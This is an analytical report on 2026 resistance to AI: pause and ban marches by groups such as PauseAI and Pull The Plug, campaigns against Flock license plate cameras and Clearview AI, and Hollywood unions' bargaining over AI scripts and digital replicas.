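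Many more people sign up for campaigns than march. Foot reports that tens of thousands joined PauseAI's campaign within days in September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings from AI researchers about human extinction. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the November rally drew at most one person for every 20 who signed up.

Attendance therefore measures how strongly a small number of people feel, and is almost no guide to how many others agree. As the July march passed a baseball stadium, Sloan guessed that most of the fans inside were closer to the protesters' view than to the AI companies'. Polls partly support him. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but far fewer made slowing it down a priority in Anthropic's survey.

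### Demands for a pause or a ban

The February march had an unusually specific demand. On the event page, *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, PauseAI UK called on the CEO of every AI company to support a pause "in principle." A CEO who agreed would have to pause only if every other developer paused at the same time and independent auditors checked that companies and countries were honoring an international treaty. Stop the AI Race made nearly the same demand in July, but its condition was only that other major labs "credibly" pause, and it did not mention auditors.

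The condition answers the objection that a company which stops alone gives its rivals the lead. It also makes the promise easy to make, because as long as one company refuses, the others can all sign and continue training new models. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already said he would support a pause in principle, according to PauseAI (2026). Sloan quotes a similar statement from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

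Sloan joined the march because its demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it. The CEOs could make their promises in an afternoon, but the treaty and the audits would take much longer. PauseAI's British branch ultimately wants an international agency to regulate a global pause. *One year of PauseAI UK* argues that such an agency could enforce the pause because the supply chain for AI chips is highly centralized.

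Stop AI, a different group from Stop the AI Race, wants a permanent ban on developing artificial general intelligence. Before a San Francisco protest in July 2025, it demanded that the American government impose one and shut down OpenAI and every other company building the technology. The demand did not depend on what other countries did.

PauseAI wants a pause until developers know how to build powerful AI safely. Joseph Miller, who directs its British branch, told Foot that with a pause "we can get things under control." Proof that advanced AI would behave as intended would remove much of PauseAI's objection, so the objection is partly about model behavior, although no update to a current chatbot would provide that proof. PauseAI also wants powerful AI to be under democratic control, which better engineering can't guarantee. Stop AI's objections include the threat to jobs, which systems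 that behave as intended would make worse.

Sloan's reasons are harder to classify. He wrote that nobody really understands how the technology operates, and that its profound effects on the economy and human psychology are very difficult to plan around. Research into how models work could resolve the first complaint, but it would do less about the effects, because he also wants society to have time to adjust.

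### Pull The Plug and democratic control

Frieda Lurken and Harry Atkinson started Pull The Plug in late 2025. Lurken also helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Atkinson is a former film story editor. The group is "not against tech" or AI, according to its *About Us*. It objects to what it calls the undemocratic control of AI by large technology companies. Its main demand is for government-funded citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions. Transformer notes that climate and economic campaigners have often proposed such assemblies but rarely made much progress.

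Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, which makes the case for the December march, accuses companies of stealing copyrighted work to build language models. It also cites misinformation, surveillance, privacy invasions, pressure on public services and environmental damage, and argues that women, trans people and racialized people suffer more of the harm. It does not mention extinction or a pause.

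Most of these complaints would remain even if AI behaved exactly as its developers intended. A model that never made a mistake would still have been trained on books without their authors' permission, and it would still need a data center. Misinformation is harder to classify, because it could mean a chatbot's errors or convincing fakes that someone deliberately used AI to make. Some of the harm to marginalized people is also hard to classify, because a biased model might treat them unfairly by mistake, but an accurate one might help officials track them.

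PauseAI wants a pause in AI development, while Pull The Plug mainly wants a citizens' assembly to make the decisions about AI. An assembly could vote for a pause, but it could also reject one and vote for more AI in hospitals and no limit on research, which would still meet Pull The Plug's main demand.

### What the London coalition agreed on

The groups behind the February march advertised it in different ways. PauseAI UK presented it as an AI safety march with a demand for CEOs. A separate sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, described how AI is reshaping the way people in Britain work, write, think and talk to each other. Both listed the same date and the same starting point, OpenAI's office.

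PauseAI afterward announced that more than 300 people had marched to demand that CEOs publicly support a pause. Many of the marchers had other concerns. Transformer's reporter often heard about data centers and water use, and several people dismissed AI as a toy for making memes and said it might harm people's ability to think. A picture-book author or illustrator had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything." A musician called Andy proposed licensing legitimate uses of AI instead of banning it. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but named extinction as his main concern.

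The speeches were just as varied. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, while Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the crowd shouted that it did not trust big technology companies to protect jobs, data or children. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organization, acknowledged the disagreements and told the crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion, to "slow down."

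That conclusion was broad enough for everyone to share, but different speakers meant different things by it. An illustrator who wants to be paid and a campaigner who fears a rogue superintelligence could both accept slower development, but a licensing fee would satisfy only the illustrator.

Transformer's reporter asked some marchers about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had dominated that week's headlines. They had not been following it, even though research by the group Social Change Lab had identified autonomous weapons as the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

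The December march was closer to Pull The Plug's politics. Its sign-up form let people join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, but people worried about extinction could only choose "other." Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* promised workers, migrants and climate activists, a procession from Notting Hill Carnival, and DJs in Trafalgar Square until 6 p.m. The announcement also introduced PauseAI alongside Pull The Plug, and Mills saw placards that read "Stop AI before it stops us." Kumar reports that protesters also feared job losses and greater inequality. Some people may have come for the music or for another cause, so attendance is weaker evidence of strong feeling about AI than it would be at a march without them.

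After the march, organizers held an assembly to discuss the results of what Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* calls Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

### Sorting the case for a freeze

Irreplaceable's October walkout combined many grievances behind a single demand to freeze AI development, which organizers hoped would give the public and Congress time to set rules. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded the group, which launched in August 2026. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the union National Nurses United, the environmental groups Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch, the consumer group Public Citizen, and Stop the AI Race.

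The table below sorts the eight main grievances in the written case for the walkout. Its last column shows whether a freeze on new development would resolve each one.

| Grievance | Would it remain if AI behaved as intended? | Kind of objection | Would a freeze resolve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone | Mostly not | Model behavior or pace | For as long as it lasts |
| Companies are racing ahead | Depends on the reason | Pace | For as long as it lasts |
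| Companies are stealing people's work | Yes | Ownership | No, because existing models would stay in use |
| Companies are destroying jobs | Yes | Deployment | Partly, because employers could still adopt current models |
| Companies are wrecking the climate | Yes | Infrastructure | Partly, because current models still need power |
| People are losing their "backyards" | Yes | Infrastructure | Partly, because companies could still build data centers to run current models |
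| Companies are surveilling communities | Yes | Surveillance | No |
| CEOs decide AI's future, and for profit | Yes | Ownership | Only if the public gains a say |

Three of these classifications are debatable. As in the polls, the fear that AI could kill everyone may be about either loss of control or deliberate misuse, although the walkout's quotation from OpenAI's Sam Altman suggests loss of control. "Stealing our work" could mean training on a writer's books or giving the writer's assignments to a machine, but training is more likely because the text lists job losses separately. The complaint about backyards may be more about companies not asking the neighbors than about noise.

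The last column shows that the demand doesn't match the reasons for it. Sloan mentions that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark often argues that businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb today's models even if development stopped immediately. If Clark is right, a nurse whose hospital already uses AI to cut staff would gain little from a freeze on the next model. Most of Irreplaceable's partners would need the rules that Congress might write during the freeze, and Congress could write those rules without a freeze.

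The signs outside OpenAI were also about different issues. KQED reports that one read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and another "Water For People, Not Data Centers," neither of which was a demand for safer models.

Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the nuclear freeze movement, which brought a million people to Central Park in 1982. That movement was far larger, and the freeze it sought addressed its supporters' main fear, whereas a freeze on AI development would do so mainly for people who fear future systems.

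### A boycott over political ties

People can object to an AI company without objecting to AI. QuitGPT, a campaign that launched in the winter of 2025–26, called for a boycott of ChatGPT over political donations to President Trump. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) summarizes the campaign's complaint as "ChatGPT is Trump's biggest donor," where "ChatGPT" must mean OpenAI or the people who run it.

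The ChatGPT boycott is closest to an ownership objection, because it concerns who controls the product and how they use their money and influence. The objection would clearly remain if ChatGPT improved. Users would give up more by leaving, but their reason for leaving would be the same. A boycotter could switch to a rival's chatbot and use AI as much as before, so the boycott is poor evidence of hostility to the technology.

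Boycotts can involve people who would never march, but outsiders have trouble counting the participants. A customer who cancels may be angry about politics or may have found something cheaper. By March, the network reported that QuitGPT was getting more attention, but attention does not show how many people quit. The network also openly sympathizes with many of the campaigns listed in its updates.

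### Whether protest against "AI" helps the companies

Researchers disagree about whether this activity has a coherent target. A 2025 report by Can Simsek and Ayse Gizem Yasar maps it across six areas: the creative industries, migration and border control, medicine, higher education, defense and security, and environmental activism. HIIG, a German research institute, summarizes the report in its article *AI resistance* (2025). The report covers quiet sabotage as well as public protest. Some artists, for example, make imperceptible changes to their images so that models trained on them work less well.

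An article by Simsek and Yasar identifies five main reasons for resistance to AI: economic worries, biased or opaque systems, safety, threats to democracy, and environmental damage. Better models could resolve some of the complaints about bias and most of those about safety, since the article's main safety example is flawed medical diagnosis. The other three reasons would largely remain. The article concludes that people resist the power arrangements around AI rather than the technology itself. But its definition of resistance already assumes this conclusion, so its examples can't confirm it. The article also predates most of the marches described here, and its five reasons don't include fear of losing control of advanced AI.

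Luccioni and LaCroix are more critical of protests against "AI," arguing that the word covers so many things that protesters end up treating it as a single being with a will of its own. In their view, this benefits AI companies, because a product that might end civilization seems very powerful and therefore valuable. It directs public fear toward hypothetical disasters and away from data, resources and the division of profits. That fear may also lead to expensive licensing rules that established companies can afford and smaller rivals can't.

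They call this an inverted moral panic. In the classic version, which the sociologist Stanley Cohen described in 1972, politicians and the press exaggerate the threat from a marginal group. They argue that in this case the people raising the alarm include the heads of the companies that sell AI. They exempt strikes, copyright lawsuits and campaigns against data centers from much of this criticism, because those respond directly to material harms.

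The written demands of PauseAI UK and Stop the AI Race specify who should act, what they should promise and under what conditions. Sloan said he would have stayed home if the march had been about "AI BAD." Pull The Plug uses "AI" loosely but is specific about who should decide and how. Some protests have a confused target. Vandals who attacked Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, left graffiti that read "BURN THE DATA CENTERS." The slogan "Freeze AI Now" doesn't specify which systems should stop.

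There is also little evidence that talk of catastrophe pushes other harms aside. Irreplaceable put extinction, jobs, stolen work and surveillance in the same short text, and speakers on corporate power shared a platform with speakers on existential risk at the London march. In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that reading about catastrophe reduces concern about immediate harms.

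Luccioni and LaCroix are more persuasive about where the protesters get their evidence. Irreplaceable's case for the walkout opens with warnings from Altman, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei and employees of both companies. PauseAI's press release relies on a statement about severe risks that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed. These campaigns do repeat the companies' description of their own products, but a warning can be true even if it helps a company's share price. Acting on the campaigns' conclusion would also cost the companies a lot of money, since a company can't sell a model it has agreed not to build.

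Luccioni and LaCroix do not measure whether protests have raised any company's value or influence, but their concern about entrenched power applies to the design of a pause. If every developer stopped at once, the leading companies would keep the best models, and no newcomer could overtake them until the pause ended. Pull The Plug's supporters would still face the few companies they accuse of controlling AI today.

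## Resistance to camera networks and police use of AI

Surveillance, one of many complaints at the marches against AI, is the main complaint in the campaign against automated license plate readers, roadside cameras that photograph every passing vehicle. The campaign spread across the United States in the summer of 2026, and many local governments met its demands. It mainly targets Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017 that sells cameras to police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations. Employers also use AI to watch their staff, but unions mostly contest that in bargaining.

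### How the cameras work

A Flock camera takes roughly six to 12 still images of each passing vehicle, according to a ZDNET article quoted by beSpacific. Software reads the license plate and identifies the vehicle's make, model, color and direction of travel, along with any damage, aftermarket wheels and bumper stickers. Police can therefore search for a vehicle without knowing its plate number.

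The system stores each sighting with its time and place. Police can put a plate on a "hot list" and get an alert as soon as a camera reads it, according to an information sheet from Flock Safety. They can also search past sightings. A network of cameras can show where a vehicle has been over days or weeks, as Seets (2026) explains in *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center.

Flock kept records for 30 days by default until August 2026, when it cut the period to seven. Each city can choose a different period and decide which other agencies may search its records. The ACLU points out that even the smallest police department can run a nationwide search, because Flock gathers the readings on its own servers. The company has more than 120,000 cameras, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026).

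The cameras count as AI because their software uses machine learning, in which a program learns from examples to recognize things such as letters and car models. Plate readers date from British terrorism investigations in the mid-1970s, long before today's AI boom. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, says companies now also let police "run algorithms to decide whether your movement patterns are 'suspicious,'" as Good Morning America reports.

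Only some opponents describe the cameras as AI. *Protests Draw Crowds, and Often, License Plate Readers Too* (2026), an explainer from the campaign site DeFlock The USA, describes cameras that log plates, times and locations, without mentioning AI. In Asheville, North Carolina, council member Kim Roney opposed "AI-fueled, for-profit surveillance tech," according to Truthout's *Resistance to Flock Cameras and Police Surveillance Is Exploding*. Analysts and advocates interviewed for ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026) thought wariness of AI had deepened unease about the cameras. The campaign is good evidence that people object to this use of AI, but weak evidence of what they think about AI in general.

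### Protests, canceled contracts and damaged cameras

In August 2026, ACLED recorded more than twice as many anti-Flock protests as in any previous month. Part of the surge came from a national week of action that DeFlock, a group that maps Flock's cameras, organized to coincide with the company's annual police convention in Atlanta.

The week included 485 events, according to ACPC's *‘It seemed like every town in America had something going on’*. More than 25,000 people registered, or about 50 per event, as Anderson (2026) reports for NPR in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*. About 80 people protested outside the convention, and a shepherd in rural North Carolina drew 30 people to an evening called "Popsicles for Privacy." Many of the events were talks, so the total isn't comparable with the 142 data center protests of July 18.

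The best available count of canceled contracts comes from Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland. By late August it had found 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes pauses and decisions not to renew. It uses the date of the vote or announcement, which may be well before the cameras are turned off.

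Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products, so 214 departures would be about 4% of that number. The company told TechSpot that it had signed about ten new cities for every nonrenewal in 2026, but it did not disclose how many cities had joined. Secure Justice counted 165 departures in that period. At that ratio, Flock would have added about 1,650 cities, a third of all the communities it serves, so the company probably defines a lost customer more narrowly than Secure Justice does.

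Some very large cities have dropped Flock. The Los Angeles Police Department let its contract expire in July, citing "serious concerns" about privacy and civil liberties (Whittaker, *Vigilantism comes for Flock*, 2026). In November, San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its cameras (DeFlock The USA, *San Diego Ends Flock Contract*, 2026). But dropping Flock doesn't always mean less surveillance. Asheville's council planned to cut back its Flock cameras while approving a contract with a competitor, Axon, and a "real-time intelligence center" for the police.

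Some opponents have damaged cameras. NPR's review of local news reports found vandalism in at least 36 states, though that figure doesn't show how many people are responsible. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, told NPR that vandals are committing a felony and that people with concerns should raise them with their city council.

### Searches linked to protests

Some of the most detailed evidence against the network comes from records of police searches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that wants cities to shut the cameras down, obtained logs of more than 12 million searches through public records requests. More than 3,900 agencies ran these searches between December 2024 and October 2025. Officers must enter a reason for each search, and EFF (2025) looked for reasons that mentioned protests.

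More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of such searches. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38. In Lubbock, Texas, officers searched 5,966 camera networks for one Tennessee license plate and gave the reason as "protest veh." Officers in Tempe, Arizona, appear to have searched for any red vehicle during a certain period. Other searches targeted an animal rights group that investigates factory farms.

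These searches make up fewer than one in 10,000 of all searches. The true number is probably higher, because about 20% of all searches had a vague reason such as "investigation." Not all of these searches were aimed at protesters. For example, an officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 after a tip about someone causing harm during protests.

EFF mainly argues that police can look up one suspect at a protest only because the cameras have recorded everyone who drove past them. That argument applies however many searches police run. *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Flock encouraged this use in a webinar that taught police how to monitor protests, parades and bike races. An objection to monitoring these events would apply even if the system worked exactly as Flock intended.

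### Which complaints would survive perfect accuracy

Of the seven main complaints about the cameras, only the one about errors would disappear if the software never made a mistake.

| Complaint | Would it survive perfect accuracy? | Kind of objection | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread plates and mistaken stops | No | Model behavior | Better software, or officers who check each alert |
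| Long storage of records | Yes | Surveillance | Faster deletion |
| Sharing with immigration authorities | Yes | Surveillance | Limits on who can search and why |
| Searches without a warrant | Yes | Surveillance | A court ruling or a new law |
| Officers who track former partners | Yes | Deployment | Audits and prosecutions |
| Cameras installed without residents' consent | Yes | Deployment | A public vote |
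| A private company running the network | Yes | Ownership | Public control, or no network |

According to Anderson, a California police department found in 2024 that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts it sent. The analytics company Infegy reports that a Los Angeles city audit found hot-list alerts were right only about a third of the time.

Wanted cars are so rare that even a tiny error rate can make most alerts wrong. Neither figure, then, means that the cameras misread most plates. Suppose a million cars pass, 100 of them are on a hot list, and the software wrongly matches one in 5,000 of the others. It would produce 100 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, even though it handled 99.98% of the cars correctly. An officer can catch many of these mistakes by comparing the photo with the listed plate before stopping anyone.

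Sharing camera data with immigration authorities was already driving opposition in 2025 (Stanley, 2025, *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*). Local officers had been running national searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Truthout reports that Cleveland officials assured residents that protections would prevent this, but journalists later found 160 immigration-related searches in about a month of logs. A local ban on sharing does little if an officer elsewhere can run the search for a federal agent.

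The most widely reported abuse is stalking by police. *The Flock surveillance cameras debate* (Saul, 2026) cites a Washington Post investigation that found at least 50 officers had been charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, found at least 16 cases in which officers lost their jobs after tracking partners or other romantic interests. Victims' complaints exposed most of these cases, and internal investigations uncovered only a few. More accurate cameras would have made it easier for these officers to track their victims.

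Software can prevent some misuse. Flock introduced a tool to block improper searches, but in one case it accepted "hehehe" as the reason for a search, according to a Gizmodo column that Saul quotes. A better filter would reject that entry, but an officer could still get past it by making up a plausible crime.

WBUR's *Amid community pushback, law enforcement defends Flock cameras* (2026) quotes Amy Tarlow-Lewis, a resident of Littleton, Massachusetts, who said "We didn't agree to be surveilled" and added that she was now paying for it. The columnist Dmitri Bolt, whom Saul also quotes, answers the complaint about consent by saying that voters kept supporting the local officials who approved the cameras. But residents who didn't know about the cameras could hardly have held officials responsible for them.

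Private ownership of the cameras becomes a practical problem when a city tries to stop using them. *City Votes to Cancel Flock Surveillance Cameras. The Company Just Ignores Them* (Charles, 2026) reports that the Minnesota cities of Plymouth and Dayton canceled their contracts, but the cameras stayed active during disputes over removal. Critics also object that Flock keeps some footage to train its AI, a complaint similar to writers' objections to AI training on their books.

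Polling suggests that the public worries most about surveillance. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) asked registered voters in September to choose their top three concerns from a list of eight. A third chose the collection of information about people not suspected of a crime, a third chose collection without consent, and 32% chose the government's ability to track people's daily movements. Even a perfectly accurate system would raise all three concerns. Black and Hispanic respondents most often chose hackers gaining access (38% of each group), which better security could help prevent.

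### Court challenges to the cameras

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and often requires police to get a warrant. Courts have traditionally held that a driver on a public road can't expect a trip to stay private. Opponents of the cameras argue that a stored record of many trips is different because it reveals where someone works, worships and sees a doctor. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about cellphone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018).

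Two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, sued over the city's network of more than 170 Flock cameras, arguing that it creates a detailed map of drivers' movements. On January 27, 2026, a federal court ruled that the program was not a "search," according to Parsi's *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*, which criticizes the decision. Judge Mark Davis warned that advances in the technology could change that conclusion. The plaintiffs appealed. Residents of San Jose, California, sued over nearly 500 license plate readers that let officers trace a driver for 30 days without a warrant. That suit was still under way in May, according to Truthout. The Institute for Justice represents the plaintiffs in both cases.

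Judges have since split on whether to grant criminal defendants' requests to exclude evidence from the cameras. In Oklahoma, a deputy looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate and received a month of location data, including more than 50 sightings across several states. In October, Judge Sara E. Hill excluded the evidence from that search and called the practice "indiscriminate mass surveillance." In November, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama found her reasoning unpersuasive and allowed similar evidence (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

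Legal commentators disagree about whether challenges to Flock cameras will succeed. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent cases indicate the cameras are unconstitutional, while Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) says such challenges are unlikely to succeed. If Davis is right that technical progress could make a network unconstitutional, better cameras would strengthen the plaintiffs' case.

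Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, has introduced a bill that would require federal agencies to get a warrant before accessing such data, according to The Week's *Tools of surveillance*. Other lawmakers want to ban the cameras.

### Clearview AI and false face matches

Flock says its cameras don't use face recognition. Clearview AI, the best-known company selling that technology to American police, copied billions of photos from websites and social media for its customers to search. People object both to the tracking this allows and to Clearview's use of their photos without permission.

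The main American lawsuits against Clearview rely on an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before they collect measurements of a person's face. To settle a suit by the ACLU in 2022, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide and to withhold it from Illinois police for five years. In March 2025, a federal judge approved a separate class-action settlement that gives the people in the photos a 23% stake, then worth about $52 million, so they will receive more if the company's value rises. Neither settlement stops police outside Illinois from using the software.

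Wrongful-arrest suits such as Dillon's and Vizcay Osorio's allege instead that the software matched the wrong face. Perfect accuracy would not help the people in Clearview's database, because police could then identify them more reliably.

### The case for the cameras

Police value the cameras because many crimes involve a vehicle. The cameras helped in the search for the man later convicted of trying to assassinate Donald Trump in September 2024, and police also use them to find stolen cars and missing people. Flock estimates that its cameras helped with more than one million investigations in 2025, though helping with an investigation doesn't always mean solving a crime.

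Evidence that license plate cameras reduce crime is limited. The policy researcher Charles Fain Lehman, whom Saul quotes, cites a 2017 study that linked plate readers to less violent crime and a 2019 study with suggestive results on theft and robbery. He concludes that cameras "probably" help. Flock has promoted research by its own employees that credits its technology with helping solve 10% of reported crime. Johnny Nhan, one of two academics who oversaw that research, told 404 Media that he would have done things much differently. He has since found police departments' data too incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis.

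Langley's main reply to critics is that cities own the data and control how long Flock stores it and who can see it. After the stalking cases, he argued that people were really concerned about the users, which angered the Fraternal Order of Police, a police union. On August 13, Flock announced the shorter default retention period and a system that locks out officers who run abnormal searches. It also added an "Evidence Mode" that preserves data for active investigations.

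The shorter period could make a real difference. If the 50 sightings in the Oklahoma case had been spread evenly over a month, a seven-day limit would have left about 12. But the seven-day limit is only a default, and the company's announcement didn't add a warrant requirement. The ACLU (2026) considers many of the changes inadequate because the threat comes from collecting and sharing so much location data. Laperruque, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, wants independent judges, rather than the company or the police, to review searches.

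Public support for automated license plate readers has fallen but hasn't vanished. In a YouGov survey of 20,000 Americans, 46% opposed police use of the cameras, more than supported it, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* (2026). A year earlier, a majority had supported it. Another poll found that 54% opposed the cameras but nearly 60% would keep existing programs, according to Police1's *Survey* (2026). Some people evidently dislike the cameras but don't want their own police to give them up, and many said that more safeguards would increase their support.

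Poll wording matters here too. A Marquette poll told Wisconsin voters that Flock's cameras let the company and police track vehicles, then asked them to choose between two descriptions, with no option to choose both. Sixty-three percent chose an unacceptable violation of privacy, and 37% chose an important police tool (The Center Square, 2026).

Some of Flock's defenders say the opposition is foreign propaganda. Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a lobbying group that doesn't disclose most of its funding, published a report attributing the opposition partly to "China-linked" activist networks. The report cites left-wing groups that have received money from Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in China. Local television stations in at least 40 markets carried the story, according to 404 Media.

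404 Media, which broke many of the stories about misuse of Flock, accepts that those groups received the money and posted about the cameras, but found no evidence that their posts had much influence. By the lobbying group's own count, conservative or libertarian accounts wrote 81% of the posts that linked Flock with data centers and could be classified politically. The group argues that these users adopted an idea from the left, but conservatives who distrust government have their own reasons to dislike being tracked. When Langley told the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, that Flock and the police were under "coordinated attack," the chief disagreed, saying that local citizens were raising concerns about surveillance.

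## What writers and performers struck and bargained for

Union contracts are unusually good evidence of what people want done about AI. A union must put its demands in writing, and its members may lose months of pay in a strike to win them. Comparing those demands with the final contract shows which ones the union gave up in exchange for others. Hollywood writers and actors struck in 2023, and writers, actors and directors all signed new contracts in 2026. Their unions bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streaming services. Video game performers struck in 2024 and 2025.

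### The writers' strike of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents more than 10,000 screenwriters. Just before its members went on strike, the guild published a table of its 15 open proposals and the studios' replies (WGA, 2023). AI is the last item. The guild wanted to ban using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using it as source material (the novel or other work that a script adapts) and training it on members' scripts. The studios rejected all three demands and offered annual meetings about technology.

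Most of the other 14 proposals concern pay, staffing or length of employment. The guild valued its whole package at $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million. It didn't value the AI protections separately, so the table doesn't show how much money writers would have given up for them.

Money was also a large part of the objection to AI. Writers feared that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them, which pays much less, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). Source material affects writers' credits and therefore their residuals, the payments they receive when a film or show is reused. Until 2026, the writer of a television episode based on source material typically received about two-thirds of the full fixed residual, according to WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. If AI text had counted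 as source material, a studio could have cut a writer's residuals by generating an outline first.

The studios thought it was too early to write detailed rules. In AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023), they argued that writers wanted to use AI themselves without changing how credits work, which is complicated because AI-generated material can't be copyrighted. They also pointed out that only a person could count as a writer under the existing contract.

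By August, the studios had offered a promise that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script (ABC News, *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios*, 2023). The guild acknowledged progress on AI but said "we are not yet where we need to be" (Audacy, *WGA says latest studio offer still falls short of demands*). The strike lasted 146 days (OnLabor, 2026).

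The contract that ended the writers' strike met one of the three AI demands in full and another in part. AI-generated text can't count as source material. A studio can still generate a script with AI, but if it hires a writer to rework that script, it must pay them as the first writer, which removes much of the financial reason for using AI. Studios must also tell writers when material they hand over is AI-generated. They can't require writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the company agrees. WGA West's *Know Your Rights* lists these terms.

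The guild did not win a ban on AI training. Fortune (2023) reported that studios could still train AI on scripts they owned and that the guild had left the issue to the legal system. The contract preserves the guild's right to argue that such training is prohibited. Authors and artists have taken a similar question to court.

Better AI would not have settled this dispute, because a model that wrote excellent scripts would have given studios more reason to generate first drafts and made writers' scripts more valuable as training data.

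### Consent and pay for digital replicas

Actors struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over digital replicas, which are AI-generated copies of real performers' voices or appearances. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, demanded informed consent and fair pay whenever a studio made a replica or used AI to change a performance substantially.

In *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), SAG-AFTRA accused studios of wanting to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use their likenesses forever without consent. This is the union's account, not the text of a studio proposal. In the table attached to the document, the union uses milder language, writing that the studios "failed to address many vital concerns."

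The 2023 contract required consent in many cases but left gaps. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes several of them and how the next contract addressed them.

- *Dubbing.* Studios could use a replica to dub a performance into another language without asking the actor. They will need consent for productions that begin filming on or after July 1, 2027.
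- *Altered scenes.* Studios could alter a performance without new consent if they kept to what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded." A studio might have relied on a script the actor had never seen. Now only a script that the actor received by the last day they performed the scene counts.
- *Replicas the studio did not make.* An actor might already have a replica, for example. Using one required consent, but the pay was open to negotiation. The minimum is now the daily rate for a performer, plus residuals if a human performance would earn them.

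Video game performers also struck over consent and pay for replicas. Their agreement requires employers to report, within 90 days of a game's release, which characters used a replica and how they calculated the performer's pay, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Without that report, a voice actor may have no way of knowing that a company generated new lines instead of recording them. The agreement also raised minimum pay by 15.17% on ratification and by 3% in each of the next three Novembers, or about 26% in total.

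SAG-AFTRA also won replica terms for commercials in 2025 without a strike. Producers normally have to give performers 48 hours' notice before a job that involves creating or using a replica, according to DLA Piper (2025).

These demands concern the use of a person's likeness and would remain even if the technology were perfect. A convincing replica can replace an actor in more scenes than a clumsy one can.

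### What writers traded in 2026

The writers' 2026 negotiations were mainly about health insurance. Their health plan had lost $122 million over two years because of rising costs and a shortage of work. TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* attributes the shortage partly to the 2023 strike. That strike, fought in part over AI, may therefore have made AI a lower priority in 2026.

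The two sides reached a deal in about three weeks. The studios agreed to $280 million in new health contributions, and the guild accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three to get them. Members will pay more for their coverage from 2027. WGAE's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) reports that members ratified the contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (90.38% in favor). Its list of gains begins with health funding and doesn't include AI.

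Accounts conflict on the new terms for training data. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports that studios must meet with the guild if they plan to license scripts for AI training, and that the guild could then negotiate pay. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) reports that the studios refused a key demand that they pay writers for such use.

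According to the WGA's summary, companies must notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system that creates new material. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, "including any remuneration for writers." This lets the guild ask for payment, but the studios don't have to agree to it.

The contract itself, in WGA (2026), sets a still narrower rule, which applies only when an unaffiliated company pays a studio for a license and the AI system is available to the public. A studio that trains its own model on scripts it owns doesn't have to give notice under this rule. The duty to notify also begins when a studio grants a license, so the guild may learn of a deal too late to influence it.

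People familiar with the talks told TheWrap that the studios didn't want to set a price because none of them was about to sign such a license. Disney's partnership with OpenAI had recently ended when OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* concluded that licensing scripts would become only "slightly more onerous."

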